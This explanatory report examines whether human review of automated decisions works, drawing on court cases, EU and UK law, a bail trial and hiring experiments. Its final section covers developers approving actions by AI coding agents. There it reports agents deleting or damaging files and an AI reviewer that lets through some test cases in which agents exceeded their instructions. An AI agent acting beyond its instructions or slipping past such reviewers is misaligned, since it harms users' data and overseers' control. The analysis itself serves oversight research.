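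In March 2021, the district court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision to deduct money from a driver's earnings. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognized such a right. On appeal, drivers sought their fraud probability scores and earning profiles, among other information. WageIndicator, summarizing the Ola ruling, reports that the court again required human oversight to be more than a "token act" and ordered Ola to give the drivers access. It also describes a privacy policy that openly provided for automated decisions without human intervention. A company with such a policy may be breaking the law, but it isn't falsely claiming that people review those decisions.

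Uber was slow to comply with the ruling against it. According to the drivers' union ADCU, the district court found in October 2023 that the company had not complied, and the penalties came to €584,000.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824,990,000, for a different set of decisions. These were temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that had received the original complaint. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in them. Uber disputes this. It said that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to the Reuters report republished by the Business & Human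 Rights Resource Centre. Uber also told Reuters that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

If those policies promised a review of these decisions and the regulator is right that none took place, this is the simplest form of policy-practice decoupling. The Krakow team is a harder case because people were present, and the dispute was over what they had to do to satisfy the rule.

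### One unread signature under four rules

The appeal court rejected a symbolic review because it read "solely" to mean "without meaningful human involvement." If it had read the word literally, two employees who signed without looking would have satisfied the rule, since software alone would not have made the decision, but the drivers would still have been unprotected.

The effect of the wording is easier to see in the benefits office. It sends out the same 100 wrong refusals whether caseworkers sign without reading or check each file against the software's own records. In a third version, caseworkers phone every applicant and have the authority, training and information to change the result. They correct 40 wrong refusals, but persuasive applicants also talk them into reversing 40 correct ones, so this office ends up with 100 wrong decisions, as in the other two versions.

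Suppose the goal in each case is to reduce the number of wrong decisions. The type of decoupling then depends on what the rule requires:

| What the rule requires | Caseworkers sign unread files | Caseworkers read the software's records | Caseworkers phone applicants but add errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signature on each refusal | Means-ends | Means-ends | Means-ends |
| A caseworker who reads each file | Policy-practice | Means-ends | Means-ends |
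| Meaningful involvement, with authority, competence and information | Policy-practice | Policy-practice | Means-ends |
| A review that reduces errors | Policy-practice | Policy-practice | Policy-practice |

If a rule requires only a signature, caseworkers who sign files without reading them have complied with it, even though their signatures look like the standard example of a policy carried out only for show. Lawmakers have to change such a rule, because stricter enforcement would only produce more signatures. If the rule requires caseworkers to read the files, the manager can fix the problem by making sure that they do.

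More surprisingly, the careful office in the second column complies with a rule to read each file but not with a rule to provide meaningful involvement, because its caseworkers lack the information they would need to find a mistake. Under the meaningful involvement rule, the agency has failed to carry out its policy even though every caseworker has worked conscientiously.

One act can also fall under several rules. Uber's internal protocols required the risk team to examine facts beyond the software's output. If the team merely confirmed the software's findings, it broke company policy, regardless of how a court interprets Article 22. Anyone who diagnoses decoupling therefore has to specify which policy they mean. If that policy is a law, they may also have to choose between its text and the regulators' interpretation of it.

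### From "solely" to "meaningful"

Article 22 restricts automated decisions but does not directly order companies to review them. Human involvement takes a decision outside those restrictions, but for years it was unclear how much involvement that requires. In guidelines from 2018, a working party of European data protection regulators said that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture." The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The working party also warned companies against "fabricating human involvement" to avoid the article. The British regulator likewise wrote in 2020 that a decision does not fall outside Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it.

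Guidelines are not law, although the Amsterdam appeal court applied the same standard. The United Kingdom went further and put the word "meaningful" into a statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone who judges this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Signing a decision without reading it should therefore no longer satisfy the British rule. But the act also lets a minister specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, so a minister could in principle accept a minimal review, and the same signature would then comply again.

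The most detailed European attempt to describe meaningful review is *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. It covers the reviewers, the software, the working process and the organization's management. It consists largely of questions that an organization can ask itself, such as how much time reviewers have, whether they must make a minimum number of decisions each day, how often they go against the algorithm, and whether they suffer for it. The draft sets no minimum time per case because the right amount depends on the decision. It also suggests planting misleading data or outputs among the cases to see whether reviewers notice.

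The draft is especially relevant to the careful office because one of its questions is whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm or, if not, can get it. In one example, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist appointment that day. According to the draft, a decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge which factors are relevant. On that reading, caseworkers who can only compare a refusal with the software's own records may not provide meaningful intervention, however diligent they are. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, recommends examining the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity and independence as well as diligence.

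The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance in July 2025. In the accompanying press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), it wrote that human intervention should contribute meaningfully to the decision-making process and not be only symbolic. The definition is slightly circular, but it emphasizes a contribution to the process, which does not have to improve the result.

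### The AI Act: systems that people can oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), these people should be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

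Article 14(2) separately states the goal of oversight, which is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A developer could supply a system with clear explanations and a working stop button, and an employer could appoint trained people to supervise it, without reducing those risks. That would be means-ends decoupling, because they would have met the requirements without achieving the goal. If the employer appointed people who had neither the training nor the authority to intervene, that would be policy-practice decoupling. The Act's wording distinguishes the two fairly well, although people could disagree about how good the oversight has to be to satisfy the word "effectively".

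Nobody can yet observe how organizations comply with these duties, because they do not apply until late 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation that postponed the obligations for high-risk systems entered into force on July 27, 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards and guidelines that should turn the legal requirements into working procedures.

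### Green's case against human oversight policies

A stricter definition helps only if reviewers can do what it requires. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that they mostly cannot. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, of which 23 were proposed or passed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two controversial American types of risk assessment, one in criminal justice and the other in child welfare. He sorted them by their central principle:

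| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR, Article 22 |
| Emphasize human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a human makes the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition |

On a literal reading, signing a decision without reading it would satisfy the policies in the first group. It would probably also satisfy many in the second, which allow reviewers to disagree with an algorithm but don't require them to consider whether they should. So for most of the policies in the survey, a rubber stamp would be means-ends decoupling. The GDPR itself is in the first group, but the regulators' guidance on it is in the third, so interpretation can change which kind of decoupling a rubber stamp is without a change in the law.

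Green objects that the first approach invites superficial review. He also points out that people already make the final decision in many of the most disputed uses of government algorithms, such as criminal justice, so restrictions on solely automated decisions do not affect those uses. He argues against the other two approaches by citing studies in which people followed bad advice from algorithms, rejected good advice, and usually made results worse when they intervened. American judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and in some places they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

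He found three elements in the documents that call for meaningful oversight. Reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information without relying too much on the algorithm. The ability to disagree is already common and, on his evidence, does not improve decisions. Explanations of an algorithm's output should help reviewers understand it, but they can make people trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong. The third element is very hard to achieve because automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check. In this report's terms, he argues that means-ends decoupling would remain even if organizations closed the policy-practice gap.

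Green's second objection is that these policies provide "a false sense of security." A government can introduce a doubtful algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the person in charge. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no use unless it is allowed to change sentences, and that it then needs to be good enough for the purpose.

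Human oversight can also shift blame. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation" and said the technology had not failed, although he had himself said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had chosen the system.

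He would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before a public agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The agency could proceed only after the public had been able to examine this justification and a democratic process had approved it. If the algorithm was unreliable or violated basic rights, adding a human reviewer would not make it acceptable.

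### Does the evidence show that people cannot do it?

Green's critics can accept most of his studies and still reject the conclusion that oversight has to fail. The studies measure particular reviewers using particular tools, many in simulated tasks. A poor average result shows that adding a human reviewer is not enough, not that every arrangement fails. Green himself calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and reports that people work better with algorithms if they must make a preliminary decision before seeing the advice.

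In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein accepts that empirical studies have consistently found no improvement in performance from human oversight, but objects to drawing general conclusions from highly stylized experiments. The law uses human overseers in different roles, such as final decision-maker or system operator, and organizations use these roles to balance efficiency, control and liability. A review that does little for accuracy may still serve another purpose. Uber's interview with the fourth driver, for instance, gave the driver a chance to respond, whether or not it made the decision more accurate.

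The Amsterdam appeal ruling later weakened Green's argument that any nominal human involvement will satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions, at least where judges ask for evidence. The Dutch guidance has since partly addressed his complaint that nobody had defined meaningful oversight. But neither shows that reviewers who meet the definition make better decisions. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) summarizes an experiment with 1,400 professionals that supports Green on that question. Participants were no more likely to follow an AI system's recommendations when it was designed to be fair.

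So the critics are right that Green has not proved human oversight impossible, but their criticism does not undermine his practical demand for evidence in advance. Article 27 of the AI Act will require some organizations to describe their oversight measures before they start using a high-risk system, which is much less than providing evidence that the measures work.

Means-ends decoupling can also occur at the level of institutional oversight. An agency could write a careful justification for every algorithm and hold the required public review, yet make as many mistakes as before. The proposal also depends on democratic approval, which makes sense for a welfare agency but is harder to apply to Uber. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* recommends a continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective, which would at least detect a review that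 looked convincing at first but later stopped working.

### When success becomes part of the definition

The EDPS paper shows why it is risky for lawmakers to try to solve the problem by requiring reviews that work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The paper defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that "improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system," and "effective" oversight as having a positive impact on outcomes. It offers these as working definitions, not as legal interpretations.

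If a regulator adopted the first definition as a rule, nobody could ever find that meaningful oversight had failed to improve decisions, because oversight shown not to improve them would no longer count as meaningful. Every failure would then be policy-practice decoupling, as in the bottom row of the table. Green's central claim would be untestable, because a defender could dismiss any study of ineffective reviewers by saying they had not provided meaningful oversight.

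The definition would also lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose an inspector visits the office where caseworkers phone every applicant and finds as many errors as before. Under a rule that requires improvement, the office has failed to comply, and the natural response is to demand more training or diligence. But the caseworkers already made every call, and more calls would not help, because persuasive applicants are not always the ones with a good case.

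There is still a good case for judging reviews by their results. An organization cannot satisfy a rule about results with signatures, and it can choose its own method, which avoids some of the rigidity that Wijen criticized in sustainability standards. This works where somebody can measure errors reliably. With benefit refusals or alleged fraud by drivers, a regulator often cannot tell which decisions were wrong, and may count something easier, such as overrides. As DLA Piper notes, a process with almost no overrides may have excellent software or reviewers who rely on it too much.

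Besides its definitions, EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Reviewers need a way to intervene, access to relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit their role. EDPS's later *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) applies to EU institutions. According to DLA Piper, it recommends tracking how many errors reviewers detect as well as how often they override the system. An inspector can check the four conditions before knowing whether decisions improved, then use the error figures to find out whether meeting the conditions made a difference.

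A rule for the benefits office could be written the same way. It could give caseworkers the authority to change refusals, require them to phone applicants, and set a separate target for reducing wrong decisions. The office that made every call would then have complied with the rule but missed the target, and its manager would know to change what caseworkers ask for on the phone. They might request a payslip or proof of address before reversing a refusal.

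## A court trial and hiring and lending experiments that measured what the human adds

The manager of the benefits office can see that her caseworkers phone every applicant, but not whether the calls improve the decisions. To find out, she would have to compare the results of the software alone, caseworkers alone, and the two together. Few organizations have all three sets of results, because a person usually has to make the final decision. Researchers have approximated this comparison by randomly withholding a machine's advice from decision-makers, or by giving different people different advice.

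### A risk score for half of the hearings

In Dane County, Wisconsin, people under arrest appear before a judicial officer called a commissioner soon after they reach the jail. The commissioner can release them on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or require cash bail, a deposit they must pay before leaving. In 2017 the county decided to give commissioners a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment, partly because of concern about racial disparities. It also agreed to test the score in a randomized trial run by Harvard's Access to Justice Lab.

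The score is based on age and nine facts about a person's criminal history. It rates the risk of a new crime and the risk of missing a court date from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag if the risk of a violent crime is high. Imai (2025), one of the researchers, listed the points in a talk about the trial. A 21-year-old gets 2 points toward the new-crime rating for his age, and in this example he gets 3 more for a charge that was already pending and 1 for an earlier misdemeanor conviction. These 6 points put him at level 4, and an earlier sentence to incarceration would add 2 points and move him to level 5. A second formula combines the ratings with local policy and recommends either a signature bond or cash bail, but the commissioner does not have to follow the recommendation.

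From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides received the score in a randomly chosen half of hearings. In the other half, a computer calculated the score but nobody at the hearing saw it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40 percent of the cases enrolled, to compare commissioners alone, commissioners with the score, and the score alone. The score never decided a case by itself, but the researchers knew what it had recommended in each one.

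Commissioners decided differently from the formula's recommendation in 30 percent of cases when they had not seen it and in 24 percent when they had. In most disagreements, the formula recommended cash bail and the commissioner chose a signature bond. The formula recommended cash bail in 36 percent of all cases, while commissioners required it in about 25 percent, whether or not they had seen the recommendation.

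These commissioners overrode 24 percent of the recommendations they saw, more than 40 times the 0.58 percent that the Polish ministry recorded, so they were not rubber-stamping them. But they also disagreed with 30 percent of the recommendations they never saw, a baseline that the Polish figures lack. Most of the overrides therefore probably reflect how they would have decided anyway. The score changed the agreement rate by only 5.6 percentage points.

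### Outcomes that nobody can observe

To compare errors, the researchers counted cash bail as unnecessary if the person would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond, and a signature bond as an error if the person then committed one.

The researchers could observe only the second kind of error. If a commissioner requires cash bail and the person stays in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done on a signature bond. Nobody learns this about someone who pays and goes home either, because the risk of losing the money may affect how that person behaves. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study determine which outcomes researchers can see.

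Individual cases provide little evidence of whether a risk score made a difference, even when the person goes free. PBS Wisconsin followed a man with several misdemeanor charges who had missed court once before. The formula recommended a signature bond, and the commissioner, who considered it a "close call," agreed. Two months later, the man came to court with no new crimes on his record. A little more than two months after that, he broke the promise he had made in signing the bond. Neither outcome shows whether the score mattered, because the commissioner might have released him without it.

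Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 people. Without the score, commissioners give 750 of them signature bonds, and 560 of the 750 stay out of trouble. With the score, they give 740 signature bonds, and 550 of the 740 stay out of trouble. Nobody knows how many of the 250 people with cash bail in the first group, or the 260 in the second, would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. But since the groups were formed at random, the total number who would do so should be about the same in each. If that number is 700, commissioners required unnecessary bail from 140 people without the score and from 150 with it. If it is 650, the figures are 90 and 100. Either way, the score led to 10 more unnecessary bail decisions.

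The researchers can therefore estimate the difference in errors without knowing the error rate itself. The method assumes that the score affects people only through the commissioner's decision. Defense lawyers also received the score, so a lawyer could have changed a client's behavior by telling the client about it, though this was probably rare. The method also assumes that seeing the score in one case does not affect the next. A commissioner who saw it in half of all hearings might have learned to predict it in the others, which would make decisions with and without the score look more alike than they should. The researchers limited the analysis to first arrests partly to reduce this risk.

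The researchers could not measure the errors of the score alone as exactly. When the commissioner and the formula both chose cash bail, the missing outcome does not affect the comparison, because both were right or both were wrong. When the commissioner chose a signature bond and the formula recommended cash bail, the outcome is on record. The missing outcome affects the comparison only when the commissioner required cash bail and the formula recommended a signature bond, which happened in 9 percent of cases without the score and 7 percent with it. The researchers calculated results for the most and least favorable outcomes these people could have had, so their estimates for the score alone are ranges.

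### What the commissioners added

Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* provides the figures behind the paper's charts. The table gives the differences in percentage points of all cases. In the last two rows, the ranges for all errors are the sums of the other two columns.

| Comparison | Unnecessary cash bail | Signature bond followed by a new crime | All errors |
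|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner with score, compared with commissioner alone | +2.4 | +1.8 | +4.2 |
| Score alone, compared with commissioner alone | +6.7 to +12.7 | −4.0 to +2.0 | +2.7 to +14.7 |
| Score alone, compared with commissioner with score | +4.2 to +10.2 | −5.8 to +0.2 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

None of the differences in the first row is statistically significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the error rate as unchanged and the estimates as relatively precise. But the standard error is 3.6 points, so the true effect on all errors could plausibly be anywhere from a 3-point decrease to an 11-point increase. The data make a large improvement unlikely but don't rule out considerable harm. Shin also warns that the data are interim and serve only to illustrate the method.

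The other two rows show that following the score alone would have led to clearly more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' decisions did, whether or not they had seen the score. The ranges for the difference in new crimes after a signature bond include zero. Leaving the decision to a person therefore spared some people unnecessary bail without a clear increase in crime.

Whether the commissioners made better decisions overall depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the data clearly favor commissioners over the score alone if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. If the two errors are equally bad, the result is ambiguous. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also analyzed violent crime, which is much rarer, and found that the data favor commissioners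 even if unnecessary bail is only about a third as bad as a signature bond followed by a new violent crime.

Commissioners may have done better because they had information that the score does not use. Imai notes that they may have a police officer's affidavit about the arrest, and that a defense lawyer may tell them about the person's family and job.

But the advantage could also come from how the county turned the ratings into recommendations. A formula that recommends cash bail for 36 percent of people will produce more unnecessary bail than commissioners who require it for 25 percent, even if both identify dangerous people equally well. With a more lenient cutoff, the score alone might have done as well as the commissioners, or better. The trial compares commissioners with only one formula, so it cannot show that they assess risk better than any formula could.

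The same caution applies to the paper's test of Llama 3, an open language model that received the same facts as the score and had to choose between the two kinds of release. Llama 3 was also harsher than the commissioners and made more errors than they did. It is far weaker than the language models of late 2026, and it did not have the affidavit or the lawyer's arguments.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which commissioners should see the score. Their best rule would provide it only when the violence flag was on and the other two ratings were relatively high. This rule would reduce errors by about 1 percentage point compared with never providing the score.

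### Different decisions, same results

The county hoped the score would reduce crime, missed court dates and time in jail, and make treatment fairer. In the summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported no significant change in any of these. Of the people whose hearings used the score, 28 percent committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27 percent of those whose hearings did not.

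Commissioners had nevertheless used the score. Among people at level 5 for the risk of a new crime, they gave signature bonds to 45 percent when they had the score and 58 percent when they did not. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. The county carried out its policy and commissioners took the advice into account, but the goals were no closer. This is means-ends decoupling. The evidence for it is unusually good because the researchers observed both the practice and the results and had a randomized comparison group.

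Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the score did not predict behavior well in Dane County. People rated high risk for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people rated low risk. The other is that bail made little difference to what people did. They estimate that only about 5 percent of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not if they had to pay a small cash bail, for example, and that the rest would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

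A rough calculation shows how much the second explanation matters. Suppose the score changes 56 decisions in every 1,000 hearings, in line with the 5.6-point rise in agreement. If the people whom bail influences are spread evenly among the cases, about three of those 56 changes would affect how someone behaves. A trial of this size could not detect so small a difference, especially since some decisions changed from cash bail to a signature bond, which would cancel part of the effect.

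The accuracy measure has a weakness, because Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct whenever the person would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would also have committed it after paying bail. A commissioner could therefore become more accurate without preventing any more crimes. They acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both options, and explain that measuring this would require stronger assumptions. A benefits office has less of this problem, because correcting a wrong refusal gives the applicant the money directly.

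Before the trial's results were in, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), a Dane County official, announced in a memo dated December 20, 2019 that all eligible defendants in custody would have a score from January 3, 2020. The final report followed four years later. Green would require evidence before an agency adopts such a tool. That can be hard, since in Dane County the follow-up alone took two years, but the county had at least arranged a trial that could show the tool did not work.

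How far these results apply elsewhere depends on what the reviewers know and can change. Commissioners have long experience of bail hearings and hear from both sides. Reviewers who see only a recommendation and a few data fields may add much less to a machine's decision. But if reviewers can change outcomes directly, better decisions may do more good than they did in Dane County.

### Recruiters and bankers with fair and unfair advice

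When a defendant is released on bail, someone can later check the outcome, but discrimination is often invisible in a single case. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would nevertheless stop a discriminatory system, in a report the Commission published in 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from a "generic" AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair. The finding that the European Data Protection Supervisor cites in its paper on human oversight comes from this report, so the two are not independent evidence.

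According to the European Commission, the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the study, adds that oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

An invented example shows why it is a bad sign when recruiters follow the generic AI as often as the fair one. Suppose recruiters choose 100 times between a man and a woman with equal qualifications. The generic AI recommends the man 70 times, and the fair AI recommends him 50 times. The recruiters follow four out of five recommendations from either system, whichever candidate it favors. With the generic AI, they accept 56 of the 70 recommendations for the man and reject 6 of the 30 for the woman, so they hire 62 men, compared with 50 when they use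 the fair AI.

The recruiters reduced the number of men from 70 to 62, but not by recognizing discrimination. Rejecting every fifth recommendation without reading it would have had the same effect. If the recruiters had noticed the bias, they would have followed the generic AI less often than the fair one, particularly when it recommended a man.

Reading each application carefully might not have exposed the bias. One man may have slightly more experience than the woman he competes with, and another may have a slightly better degree, so a recruiter can find a respectable reason for each recommendation. The bias appears only when somebody counts the recommendations. A company whose recruiters conscientiously review each case could therefore discriminate as much as one whose recruiters accept every recommendation. This would be means-ends decoupling in the first company.

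The professionals may also have shared some of the system's biases, in which case its advice would have seemed reasonable to them. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but not bias by nationality. Changing the software therefore reduced gender bias more than the human check did. Bias by nationality remained either because the fair AI was not fair enough or because the professionals kept their own preferences. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since their choices reflected their preferences to the same degree whether they used an AI or decided alone. This does not fit the idea that they stopped thinking once a machine gave them an answer.

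The Commission hoped to learn whether the problem requires "hard" interventions, which restrict people who deliberately misuse AI, or "soft" ones, which help people who mean well. The results suggest that good intentions are not enough, but they do not necessarily support "hard" interventions. Recruiters who cannot recognize biased advice need different information, such as figures on whom the system has recommended.

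The participants did this kind of work for a living, so the results are more relevant to employers and banks than a test on members of the public would be. In a real company, however, a recruiter may interview the candidates, talk to colleagues or have to defend the choice to a manager, any of which could make the review better or worse. In a case study of real lending, HIIG concluded that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous credit decisions. A case study cannot show how many decisions would have been worse without the human, but it covers situations that an experiment with prepared applications tends to leave out, such as a loan officer asking about a strange entry in an account. Participants in an experiment can usually only accept or reject what is on the screen.

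### Corrections in the wrong places

People can also make a system less accurate by correcting it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an online experiment in which 292 participants made predictions. Participants chose whether to rely on an algorithm or on another, equally accurate participant. Some had to accept the prediction they received, while others could adjust it.

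Sele and Chugunova found that participants chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time and were 7 percentage points more likely to choose it when they could adjust its predictions. But participants were less likely to intervene when the predictions were at their worst, and having a human in the loop made the final predictions less accurate.

Suppose an algorithm makes five predictions, four of them off by 2 points and one off by 20. A participant moves each of the four good predictions by 3 points, up or down at random, and leaves the bad one alone. Half of the changes raise the error from 2 to 5 and the other half lower it to 1, so the average error of the four rises from 2 to 3, and the average of all five rises from 5.6 to 6.4. A manager who counted interventions would conclude that the participant had engaged with four of the five cases.

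The participants in this experiment looked at the predictions and changed some of them, which is, at least in form, what a human in the loop is supposed to do. If the purpose of the review was accuracy, the result is means-ends decoupling. But an organization may add human review mainly to make people willing to use its software, and by that standard the review worked.

Letting people adjust an algorithm's answers can make them more willing to use it, which can sometimes make up for the accuracy lost through their adjustments. If people are wrong 30 percent of the time on their own, an algorithm is wrong 20 percent of the time, and 70 out of 100 people use it, the overall error rate is 23 percent. If the option to adjust its answers persuades seven more people to use it, the overall rate still falls, provided that their adjustments raise the algorithm's error rate by less than about 0.9 percentage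 points. In the experiment, the alternative was as accurate as the algorithm, so persuading more people to choose the algorithm did not improve accuracy.

In a summary of the work, Sele and Chugunova write that the trade-off probably depends on how reliable the algorithm is, how expert the reviewer is, and whether the reviewer can see and understand the information behind the recommendation. This limits what a benefits office can learn from the experiment. An experienced caseworker who phones an applicant may spot a large error more easily than someone predicting numbers online, because the error appears as a factual mistake, such as a job the applicant never had.

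Better software can make reviewers less careful, so it does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters evaluated résumés with the help of either a better or a worse AI. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse one stayed alert and improved with practice. For example, a benefits office's software might wrongly refuse 10 percent of applicants, with caseworkers correcting half of these errors and leaving 5 percent. If an upgrade lowered the software's error rate to 6 percent but the caseworkers relaxed and corrected only one error in ten, 5.4 percent of applicants would still be wrongly refused, slightly more than before the upgrade.

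### Advice before or after a first judgment

*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines how the organization of the work can weaken a review even if the reviewer keeps full authority to change the result. It concentrates on when the reviewer sees the algorithm's advice, how much the system condenses the case information, and how many cases the reviewer has to handle. The paper calls the combined effect the "optimisation trap." To work faster, an office may show the recommendation first, shorten the file to a summary and raise the daily quota, which leaves reviewers with little basis for disagreeing even though they still have the right to.

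The paper tests this idea in a simulated welfare office where all the reviewers were language models. Four open-source models decided on eligibility, while a set of equations tracked how the reviewers divided their attention and how much they trusted the algorithm. The simulation produced 16,070 decisions over 120 simulated working days.

In some runs, the model saw the algorithm's recommendation before forming a provisional view of the case, and in others it had to assess the case first. In routine cases, all four models corrected fewer of the algorithm's errors when the recommendation came first, by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points. If reviewers in the benefits office corrected 60 of the 100 wrong refusals after making their own assessment, a drop of this size would mean they corrected only 17 to 43 when they saw the recommendation first.

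When the algorithm became more accurate on routine applications, reviewers also relied on it more in unusual ones, but only if they saw its recommendation first. This resembles what happened to Dell'Acqua's recruiters, and it suggests that an independent first judgment might protect against the extra reliance. For applicants with missing documents or income from gig work, however, shifts in the reviewers' attention did not reliably improve accuracy.

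The paper treats these results as directional evidence, not as estimates of human behavior. A language model may weigh a recommendation heavily because it appears early in the text, whereas a caseworker may ignore it out of habit or distrust. The models also do not get tired, worry about a bonus or fear a manager's reaction. The limits on attention and the changes in trust came from equations, so the results depend partly on the assumptions behind those equations. The numbers should therefore not go into a forecast for a real office, although they are more directly relevant to organizations that use language models as reviewers.

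The effect of timing is the most believable result, because it agrees with the research on preliminary decisions that Green cites. An office could adopt this order without giving its reviewers any new powers. In the benefits office, caseworkers would open each application and record whether they would grant it before seeing the software's decision. But they would have to do this for approvals as well, because a queue containing only refusals would reveal what the software had decided. The caseworkers would then assess every application themselves, which is the work the office bought the software to avoid.

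## Developers approving the actions of AI coding agents

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read files, edit code and run commands on a developer's computer. Some of these commands can delete data or send it elsewhere. To prevent damage, many agents ask the user's permission before such an action and do nothing until somebody answers. A caseworker reviewing automated refusals, by contrast, can confirm a batch in seconds or never open the queue. The agent's design guarantees that a person decides, but not that the person has read the request.

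### What a permission request shows

Most of the published data concern Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it needs the user's permission to change files or run most commands, but not to read files. In an example from Anthropic's product documentation, a request to run a program's tests shows the user a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and a line stating that it requires approval. The user can allow the command once, allow it and stop further requests for similar commands, or refuse. Some requests also let the user switch to an automatic check.

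An agent can show a file edit as a diff, which displays the lines it will add and remove. But according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line, which gives the user much less information. A short command may start a long script that the request doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the requests had given them too little information (some reports fall into both groups).

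### How often users say yes

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of permission requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97 percent. Neither article gives the number of requests or the period covered, so the increase may reflect a change in the users or in what the agent asks about.

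Both figures also exclude everything users had allowed in advance. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a permission request. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex, inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within limits set beforehand, and the other 720 would have required a user's permission. A second AI model reviewed the 720 and approved 713.

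### Why they say yes

If nearly all requests are harmless, even a careful user will approve nearly all of them, and there is no decoupling. The OpenAI sample supports this explanation because the automatic reviewer approved 99 percent of requests, slightly more than Claude Code's users did. However, the reviewer failed to stop about 10 percent of artificial test cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions.

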